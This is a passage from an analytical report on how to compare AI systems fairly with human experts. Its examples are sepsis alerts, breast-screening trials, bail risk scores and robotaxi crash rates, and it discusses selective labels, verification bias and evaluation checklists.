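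One likely cause was the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the patient's score goes up, and the model gets credit for a prediction the doctor had already made.

Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. This time the results supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the study found 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so its performance no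 longer depended mainly on what doctors had already suspected.

The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The 60% does not cover patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there to 42%. That is a harsh measure, because doctors may well have recognised these patients' illness on arrival, but a hospital deciding how many nurses it can do without would need the lower figure.

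The study's definition of sepsis also depends on doctors, because a patient counted as septic only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model flagged a septic patient whom the doctors never treated, the study counted the correct alert as a false alarm and did not record the doctors' mistake, which biases the results against the model. The results could also be biased in the model's favor, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this second effect was small. They did not study whether the model saves lives.

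In August 2025 Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version of the model and that more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

A randomised trial can remove most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the AI and researchers look for missed disease the same way in both groups. The best example in medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, two read those scoring 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

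The trial's results on interval cancers and sensitivity come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Its other results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The counts of interval cancers are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

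| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are the most important result for a fair comparison. The researchers followed every woman for two years, so a cancer missed at screening counted against the method that missed it if a doctor diagnosed it in that time. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

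The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 65 higher (420 against 355). Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be of a kind that went undiagnosed in the other group for the two years.

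Some of the 65 extra detections in the AI group were presumably real cancers caught early, which the next screening would otherwise have found. Others may have been growths that would never have caused harm. If all 65 were harmless, the AI group's sensitivity for the rest would be about 77%, and the gain would be 3 percentage points instead of 7. If the other group had 65 undetected dangerous cancers, its true sensitivity would be 62%, and the gain would be much larger. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early growths, which counts against the idea that the extra detections were harmless. The next screening round should help to settle the question.

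In this trial, AI replaced most of the second readings by radiologists, who made 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. At least one radiologist still looked at every examination. The software failed to process 342 examinations, and those women received the normal reading by two radiologists. The researchers rightly kept them in the AI group, so that group's results include cases in which radiologists did the work after the software failed. AJMC reports that Gommers, the lead author, said the results do not support replacing health professionals and may justify using AI to ease their workload.

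### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

The German study PRAIM was over four times as large, with 461,818 women at 12 sites, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every mammogram. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them had used the software, which labelled some examinations "normal" and warned radiologists if they had passed over a highly suspicious one.

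After adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the other group 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit comes from the adjustment. The adjustment also reversed the result for recalls, from 16% more in the AI group to 2.5% fewer.

The correction was needed because the radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing their software. Some read the easy examinations with the AI and switched to their usual program for the difficult ones, which put those in the other group. Drivers who use Tesla's system mainly on easy roads create a similar problem. In this study, however, the researchers had the AI's score for every woman in both groups, so they could correct for it. They also tested the method on a dummy treatment that should have had no effect,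 and found almost none. The correction is credible, but the result is less secure than MASAI's. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM is unusual in recording cancers that the software caught after a radiologist missed them, as well as cancers that radiologists caught after the software missed them. The software's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 1,905 women they recalled after the software had labelled their examinations normal.

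Eisemann and colleagues used these records to estimate what would happen if nobody read the examinations labelled normal, 57% of the total. The detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would be 15% lower. This is the study's strongest argument for automation, but it has the gap described at the start of this section. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found among the "normal" examinations, but it cannot account for those that the software and both radiologists missed, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers. The estimate also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well if they saw only these.

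### From assistance to replacement

A trial that compares doctors using AI with doctors working alone measures what the AI adds to a doctor, not how well the AI performs alone. Treating its results as a measure of the AI alone could overstate or understate the AI's performance. PRAIM's radiologists corrected some of the software's misses, so the software alone would have done worse on those patients. They also rejected 1,156 of its warnings, and if some of those women had cancer, the software alone would have done better on those cases.

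The closest evidence on replacement in breast screening comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study in which AI and two radiologists read the same mammograms independently. Dembrower and colleagues found that AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. Any examination flagged by the AI or a radiologist went to further discussion, so cases that only the AI flagged were followed up too, which removes much of the verification bias. But radiologists held that discussion and decided whom to recall, so "AI alone" means that AI did the first reading alone.

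Software can also fail unnoticed at a new site if nobody else is reading the same images. Researchers who had tested Google's system on old British mammograms ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold for flagging a patient.

There is less evidence of this kind for language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from medical AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks findings in images. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues reused figures for assisted doctors from two trials of GPT-4. In both trials, doctors were randomly assigned to work with or without the model, and both groups' answers were marked by the same rules. Doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnosis and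 7 points higher on treatment decisions. The doctors worked on written cases, so the trials did not measure missed illness or harm in real patients.

On the same cases, the newer o1-preview model working alone beat doctors assisted by an older model by 21 and 48 points. Part of that gap comes from the better model, and part may come from doctors who ignored good advice. A hospital that looked only at the assistance trials would conclude that language models barely help with diagnosis, but if it looked only at the model's own scores, it might conclude that it no longer needs the doctor. Neither result shows what would happen to patients if the model made the decisions.

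## Risk scores against judges when outcomes are missing

A hospital can pay to follow up the patients its software cleared. A court can't do the same for defendants whom a judge jailed before trial, because they have no chance to skip a court date or commit a new crime outside. Court records therefore show the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then disappears, but not when the judge jails someone who would have come back.

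*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name in machine learning. Selective labels are outcomes observed only when an earlier human decision allowed them to occur. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats verification bias in medicine as a closely related problem.

Many US courts give judges a risk score calculated from facts such as age and criminal record. The main argument for relying on it is that it predicts defendants' behavior better than judges do. Testing that argument requires finding out what jailed defendants would have done if released. Without those outcomes, a judge who jailed everybody would have no recorded mistakes.

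### Scores tested only on released defendants

Checking how well the algorithm predicts which released defendants fail is a poor test if judges notice things that the data omit. Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical in the data, but half have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back to court. The judge releases those 500 and jails the others.

| | Judge's decision | Defendants | Would fail if released |
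|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives in court | Released | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| No relatives in court | Jailed | 500 | 250 (50%) |

An algorithm trained on the released defendants predicts that 10% of people with this record will fail. When its developers test it on other released defendants, 10% of them do fail, so the prediction appears correct. If the county then let the algorithm decide, it might release all 1,000 defendants, and 300 would fail, three times as many as predicted. The county's data could not have revealed this error beforehand.

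The size of this error depends on why judges jail people. If the judge had jailed the second group for a reason unrelated to risk, such as scruffy clothes, both groups would fail equally often and the 10% would be correct. A judge who is prejudiced against some group may release its members only when they seem exceptionally safe. That group then looks safer in the algorithm's data than it is, so the algorithm may be more lenient towards its members than the facts justify.

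Reweighting the released defendants to resemble the jailed ones doesn't reliably correct for the missing outcomes. It assumes that the data contain everything relevant that the judge saw, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such corrections often fail even when that assumption holds. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the records contain no released defendants of that kind to reweight.

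### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which works around the missing outcomes by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others. The researcher takes the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and ranks them by the algorithm's risk scores. The researcher then counts the riskiest as jailed until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge, and compares failures among those still released with failures among the defendants the stricter judge released.

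Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail. The algorithm jails the 10 of those 90 it rates riskiest, 6 of whom would have failed, which leaves 80 released and 12 failures. A stricter judge with similar cases also releases 80 of 100, and 15 fail.

| | Released, of 100 | Failures | Failures avoided, compared with the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | |
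| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 80 | 12 | 6 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 15 | 3 |

The algorithm has 20% fewer failures than the stricter judge at the same release rate. Jailing 10 of the 90 at random would have avoided 2 failures, so the stricter judge's extra detentions did only slightly better than chance. The method doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because the algorithm only chooses whom to jail from people whose behaviour after release is already on record. But each judge would need about 1,000 cases before a gap between 12% and 15% could be distinguished from chance.

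The first assumption is that the judges have similar caseloads, which is reasonable if the court assigns cases by rota or at random. If the stricter judge works nights and sees riskier people, the 15 failures partly reflect harder cases, and the comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formally requires that the assignment of judges be unrelated to anything the data omit, and that judges apply different rules even to defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

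The second assumption is that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released them. This fails if the stricter judge also orders supervision for the people they release, since supervision could change how many of them return to court.

Contraction also leaves the lenient judge's own 10 detentions in place, so the 12 failures result from the judge's decisions followed by the algorithm's. An algorithm working alone might have released some of those 10 people, who may well have been the most dangerous in the group. Because it keeps those detentions, contraction also can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use algorithms to reduce jail populations.

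Judges can also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* discusses a study of radiologists in which those who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, a pattern that a difference in caution alone would not produce. In the bail example, the algorithm would benefit from the lenient judge's skill if that judge were very good at spotting the 10 worst risks. If the stricter judge were poor, beating that judge would be weak evidence of how the algorithm compares with the rest of the court.

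Researchers who doubt these assumptions can still calculate a range of possible values. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for cases in which the judge has more information than the algorithm. It needs further assumptions to give single figures, including that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing.

### The New York simulations

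The best-known result in favour of algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The study used records of about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released just under three-quarters of the defendants. The researchers trained a model on some of the released defendants to predict failure from the current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on others.

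In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and smaller racial disparities in who went to jail.

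Comparisons between lenient and strict judges support the direction of this result. The exact percentages are less certain because the main simulation ranks all defendants, including those whom judges jailed. It uses released defendants with similar records to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the jailed defendants were riskier than their records indicated, like the 500 without relatives in court, the true gains are smaller than the simulated ones. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the algorithm's recommendations, which is a different policy from showing a judge a score.

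Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. Suppose a judge jails a defendant with a 20% chance of missing court who has threatened a witness, and releases a single parent whose chance is 30%. If decisions are scored only on missed court dates, the judge jailed the wrong defendant, although many people would agree with the judge. The researchers could check some other aims, such as preventing violence and treating races equally, and the algorithm still did better than the judges on those. They had no data on others, such as keeping a parent at home.

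*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) starts from the same problem. An odd-looking decision may not be a mistake, because researchers don't know what decision-makers want or everything they know. Rambachan developed a test for decisions that no plausible combination of aims and private information could explain, and estimated that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic errors about risk. This is a more modest claim than a 24.7% cut in crime, but it relies less on guesses about the jailed defendants. It supports overruling some judges on some kinds of case, but not replacing all of them.

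### Rearrest as a record of crime

Even for released defendants, outcomes are recorded selectively. Courts log missed hearings themselves, so records of failure to appear are fairly complete. But most studies measure new crimes by counting rearrests, which miss crimes that police never learn about or never find a suspect for. Some arrests are also mistaken, so the counts include false entries.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 300 of every 1,000 released defendants commit a new crime. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 150 of them, but arrest only 75 in the second. An algorithm that uses home address will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and will appear accurate when its developers test it on rearrests. A judge who treats both neighbourhoods alike will appear less accurate, despite being closer to the true rates of reoffending.

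Scoring the judge and the algorithm on the same rearrests does not remove this bias. The algorithm is trained and tested on arrests that reflect the police's habits, so the error mostly favors the algorithm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that extra information, such as where a defendant lives, can make a model better at predicting arrest and worse at predicting crime. Developers who judge their model by its accuracy on arrests would keep the address in and wrongly conclude that it had improved the model.

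### The Wisconsin trial

A randomised trial can avoid several of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on bail decisions in 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

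The PSA is a simple checklist by the standards of current AI. It uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines those scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

Random assignment makes the missing outcomes cancel out, even though it does not reveal what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same unknown number, *N*, of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people in the group without the score and 580 in the group with it, the unnecessary cash bails number *N* − 560 and *N*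 − 580. The score has prevented 20 unnecessary cash bails, whatever *N* is. The other kind of error, a signature bond followed by a rearrest, appears in the records of both groups. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in error rates without knowing either rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the judge's decisions with and without the score. Seeing the score did influence the judge, who disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. They also looked for the kinds of case in which showing the score would help most, and found that showing it only in those cases would cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

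No defendants in the trial had the score alone decide their bail, so the researchers could only put limits on how it would have done. In an earlier version of the study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the counts needed to see how this works. These are the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
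| Judge sets signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the score and the judge agree, they make the same errors, so the comparison depends on the defendants on whom they disagree. The score alone would have imposed cash bail on 195 defendants, whose behaviour is known. Another 89 received cash bail only because of the judge, and how they would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. At best for the score, none of the 89 would have been rearrested, and it would have avoided 89 unnecessary cash bails. To make no more errors than the judge, it could then impose at most 89 unnecessary cash bails among the 195, so at least 106 of them (54%) would have to have been rearrested. The rearrest rate across the whole study was 25%. This calculation ignores chance variation, but it shows how a trial can establish which of the two makes more errors even when some outcomes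 are unknown.

According to the study's summary, replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance". The evidence for this is clear for unnecessary cash bail, but less clear for all errors together when the outcome is a new crime. In that case, the judge did significantly better only if one unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one signature bond followed by a rearrest. A reader who thinks the new crime is the worse mistake therefore can't conclude that the judge beats the score. The score did not do significantly better than the judge at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. The 2024 version reports clearer results for missed court dates and violent crime, with the score alone having a significantly higher total error rate for both.

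The trial does not contradict the New York simulations, because the two made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate constant and compared who went to jail. In Wisconsin, the rates differed, with the score recommending cash bail in 36.5% of the cases above and the judge setting it in 25.2%. Much of the score's excess of unnecessary cash bail may therefore come from the cut-off in the county's formula, which officials could change without altering any prediction. The trial does not show how the score would compare with the judge at the judge's own rate.

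Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it too imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. A current model might do better, but it would still lack the information the judge heard in court. All these results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, from a single county. The researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

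### Untrained people against COMPAS

The most quoted result against risk scores comes from a comparison with people recruited online, not judges. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) showed these participants short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. The researchers compared their answers with COMPAS, a commercial score that, according to *Psychological AI*, US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants.

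On 1,000 defendants, COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time. Individual participants averaged 62%, and a majority vote among the 20 people who judged each defendant reached 67%. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Many writers concluded that the score predicted no better than amateurs, and *Psychological AI* repeats this.

In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got almost the same result. But algorithms outperformed people on three other datasets. Two features of the original experiment's design greatly affected its result.

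Dressel and Farid's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which presumably taught them how common reoffending was in the sample. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. Judges get no such immediate feedback. They may hear months later that a released defendant was rearrested, and they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done. Selective labels therefore hamper judges as well as the researchers who study them, and a test with instant feedback makes the human baseline too strong.

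The way the cases were presented also mattered. The original descriptions contained only a handful of facts, most of them useful for prediction, so someone had already largely decided which facts mattered. When Lin and colleagues supplied a richer set of risk factors, closer to what real case files contain, algorithms again did better than people.

The choice of measure can exaggerate these gaps. If 11% of defendants are rearrested for a violent crime, someone who answers "no" every time is right 89% of the time without distinguishing between defendants. An algorithm calibrated to the overall rate will score far above a person who overestimates it, even if both rank defendants by risk equally well. That is a real advantage, but telling people the rate would remove much of it.

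The two studies together show that COMPAS had little advantage over informed amateurs on one easy-to-read set of cases, and that people do worse under conditions closer to those in court. They don't show how judges compare with COMPAS, because judges have experience the online workers lacked and they see the defendant.

### Staff who overrode wrong scores

Tests of this kind also assume that the software works as designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score calculated from county records and decide whether to send an investigator. For a time after the launch, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores shown and the staff's decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

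The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look at the family's records. If the county had automated the decision, it would have acted on every wrong score.

This is another example of people correcting a machine's errors, and it came to light only because researchers could reconstruct what the score should have been. The county's ordinary data would have shown that a staff member disagreed with the software, but not whether that person was correcting an error or making one. A later study that counted every override as a departure from the best prediction would have recorded some of these corrections as mistakes.

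The study measured how often staff followed the score. It did not establish that overrides are usually right or that children were safer as a result. Outcomes are also recorded selectively, because if nobody investigates a call, the county learns that a child was in danger only if something else brings the family to its attention. The Wisconsin trial, where the score had no known fault, is less encouraging about human corrections. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the judge was overriding the score in the right cases.

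### The case for statistical prediction

The argument for formulas is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and found that simple statistical rules nearly always predicted at least as well as trained experts. Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 studies in medicine, psychology and other fields and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. The methods were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

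This evidence is strong because it comes from many fields and doesn't depend on one company's data. It also has a convincing explanation, which is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while an expert weighs them differently from case to case. When the outcome is clear, the formula and the person have the same facts, and many similar decisions have to be made, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the formula will do at least as well. Anyone who defends human judgement in such a task should have to show what it adds.

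But some of the classic evidence has selective labels too. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose department admitted the graduate applicants with the highest average ratings from professors. Dawes found that adding up an applicant's undergraduate grades, test scores and the rigour of their college predicted first-year performance better than those ratings did. Only admitted applicants had first-year results, and nearly all of them had high ratings. A rating that barely varies among the students can't predict much about which of them will do well, even if it was good at screening out weak applicants. The grades and test scores probably varied more. The missing outcomes therefore make the professors look worse than they were, and the formula's real lead was probably smaller.

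Meehl also recognised that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula lacks. His example was a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The call staff in Allegheny County sometimes knew facts of this kind. Such facts are rare in most kinds of work, and experts tend to think they have found one when they haven't, so letting people override a formula freely often makes its predictions worse. How often the exceptions are real has to be measured for each task.

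These studies also cannot show what a court should do with a prediction. Two counties could agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and still disagree about whether that justifies jail, and a more accurate score would not resolve that disagreement.

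## How to make a comparison fair

A comparison of error rates is useful only if it fits the decision at hand, so a fair comparison starts by naming that decision. Lin and colleagues call starting with the available data instead a recurring mistake.

### Choices to make before seeing the results

The decision determines the human baseline, and also which version of the AI system to measure.

| Decision | AI side | Human baseline |
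|---|---|---|
| Whether a city should allow more robotaxis | The whole service, including remote staff | Current drivers on the same streets |
| Whether a careful driver should take a robotaxi | The same service | Sober, attentive drivers in modern cars |
| Whether a carmaker should let drivers look away | The software without a supervising driver | People driving without the software |
| Whether a clinic should drop its second radiologist | One radiologist with the AI | Two radiologists |
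| Whether a court should follow a score automatically | The score alone | Judges who jail the same share of people |

The baseline for careful drivers is the hardest to measure because their mileage is unknown. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a workaround by Noah Goodall. He used studies that monitored people's everyday driving to estimate how much riskier it is than driving that is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, then adjusted overall crash rates accordingly. The result is approximate, but it is more useful for answering the passenger's question than a precise figure for all drivers.

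Before they see any results, evaluators should also write a plan that fixes the outcome definition and the measure of exposure. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, even if the AI and the humans are equally good. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, recommend publishing the human benchmark while a fleet has driven few or no miles. The plan should name the outcomes, the data sources and the adjustments, and estimate how many miles a significant result will take. Waymo has dropped outcomes from its main page after publishing results for them. Its reasons were good, but readers could check such changes more easily if they had a plan to compare them with.

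The period a comparison covers also affects its fairness. Scanlon and colleagues discuss several compromises between an all-time average and separate figures for each software version, such as reporting after every fixed block of miles or giving recent miles more weight, and suggest publishing more than one. Evaluators should choose the periods before the analysis, so that nobody can pick the most flattering ones afterwards.

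### Recording and judging both sides

The best rule for recording failures is one that a machine can apply to both the humans and the AI. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the event data recorders in ordinary cars. Recorders that meet the federal standard must save data when an impact changes the car's speed by 5 mph, even if no airbag deploys. A comparison that counted only impacts above that threshold would exclude most scrapes for both robotaxis and human drivers, and it wouldn't depend on who called the police.

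If the two records were kept under different rules, an evaluator can cut down the fuller one, as the insurance institute did with robotaxi crashes, or scale up the sparser one, as Waymo does with human injuries. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a result that holds under both is more convincing than a result from either alone.

When people have to judge an event, they should not know whether it came from a human or an AI. Brodeur and colleagues achieved this for most diagnoses by putting every list into the same format. This is harder with crashes. The insurance institute's reviewers knew that every report they read involved an automated vehicle, because only those reports needed sorting. A blinded study would mix in crashes by human drivers, taken from dashcams or in-car recorders, and rewrite all the accounts without company names or sensor readings. At least two people should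 judge each event, and the study should report how often they disagreed.

A fair comparison should separately count the errors that people catch before they take effect. Suppose software drafts 1,000 prescriptions with 20 dangerous errors, and pharmacists catch 15, so 5 reach patients. Suppose doctors make 12 dangerous errors in the same number of prescriptions, and the same pharmacists catch 4, so 8 reach patients. The software would be the better choice if pharmacists check the prescriptions, but the worse choice if they don't. The hospital can learn this only if the pharmacists record the errors they catch from both the software and the doctors.

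For failures that harm nobody, such as blocking an ambulance or illegally passing a school bus, figures for human drivers are hard to find. A city could use the same roadside cameras to count these failures by both human drivers and robotaxis. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British report on how a regulator might track automated vehicles, recommends combining crash rates with "leading" indicators, which give warning before harm occurs. These indicators produce far more data than crashes, but their link to risk is not yet established, so a fleet with half as many near misses as human drivers may not have half as many deaths.

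Finally, the evaluators should report uncertainty from chance and from their own choices. Uncertainty from chance depends mostly on the smaller record. Waymo's record, for example, has 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, so once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly narrows the uncertainty interval. To show the uncertainty from their choices, the evaluators should report the range of results across all reasonable baselines and adjustments.

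### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues' "evaluation contract" is a written statement of what has to be true for a set of records to support a claim. They designed it for any deployed AI system. It addresses four kinds of mismatch between records and claims:

| Mismatch | Example | What the contract must state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Using test drivers' takeovers as a measure of safety | The ability in question, and why the outcome measures it |
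| Exposure | Comparing crash counts without mileage | The activity in which failures could have occurred |
| Domain | Applying results from Phoenix to snowy highways | The places, users and conditions the claim covers |
| Capture | Comparing automatic logs with voluntary reports | How events enter the record, and which are missing |

Under capture, they also discuss governance, meaning who holds the data, who chose the comparison and whether outsiders can check it. Their paper's table lists governance as a fifth mismatch.

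If Tesla stated the assumptions behind its claim that Full Self-Driving has seven times fewer major collisions, few people would treat it as proof that the software drives better than they do. The claim would then be that Teslas using the software under driver supervision, on miles the drivers selected, had airbag crashes one-seventh as often as US vehicles of all ages had tow-away crashes.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contract is still only a concept, and nobody has shown that it changes what companies publish. It also sets no pass mark, so a company could disclose a serious mismatch and make the claim anyway. Their most practical advice is to make the evaluation part of the system's design, because if a company doesn't record exposure and failures from the start, it may be impossible to recover them later.

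### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) gives more detailed guidance for crash rates. It grew out of a two-day meeting in Washington in January 2024. Of its 15 authors, seven worked for companies developing automated vehicles (four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics), four for insurers or the insurer-funded IIHS, and four for universities or research institutes. IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) says the checklist should also help readers judge the quality of studies.

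It has 15 recommendations, five each on study quality, transparency and interpretation. The most important is to match the two sides on both crashes and exposure. Another is to be cautious about inferring deaths from minor crashes, because fatal and minor crashes can have different causes.

The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile. With miles per crash, the measure used in Tesla's safety reports, two systems can have the same lead over human drivers but reduce crashes by different percentages. Suppose one automated system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both lead by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer.

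When some bias remains, Scanlon and colleagues recommend testing how much it matters, or choosing the assumption that makes the automated system look less safe. With the second approach, the true benefit should be at least as large as the reported figure. This is sensible for a company that wants to prove its cars are safer, and it works against the interests of nearly half the checklist's authors. It is less suitable for a regulator considering a ban, who also needs to know how much the ban might reduce safety. Reporting both ends of the range would serve both the company and the regulator.

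No one enforces the checklist, though Waymo's researchers published their own assessment of one study against it. The recommendations are also for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so they don't deal with the problems of driver assistance.

The checklist helped prompt work on an ISO document, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (TS 25536), which was still a working draft in June 2026. It will recommend practices for assessing automated vehicles after deployment, but its scope excludes near misses and other outcomes without a crash, such as a blocked ambulance.

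### Bounds on missing outcomes

Researchers can often calculate how much gaps in existing records could affect the comparison, although good design can't fill those gaps afterward. The most cautious method, which the economist Charles Manski developed, is to work out the best and worst results that the missing outcomes allow.

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 patients and the hospital later learns the truth about 800 of them. The AI was wrong about 80 of those 800. If it was right about all of the other 200, its error rate is 8%, and if it was wrong about all of them, the rate is 28%. Doctors assessed 1,000 similar patients with complete follow-up and were wrong about 150, or 15%, so the AI's error rate could be lower or higher than theirs.

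| Assumption about the 200 missing patients | AI error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8–28% |
| The AI erred at least as often as on the other 800 | 10–28% |
| It also erred at most three times as often | 10–14% |

The AI did better only under the last assumption. It loses its lead if it was wrong about more than 35% of the missing patients (70 people), which is 3.5 times its error rate on the others. A doctor who knows why those patients are missing can judge whether such a high error rate is likely. If they moved house, it probably isn't, but if many went to another hospital because they got worse, it might be.

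Bounds are often too wide to show whether the human or the AI performs better, which is useful for a hospital or court to know before it acts on a single figure. Extra information can narrow the bounds. For bail decisions, a method called contraction does this with data from judges who release nearly everyone.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many failures are missing from two incomplete lists:

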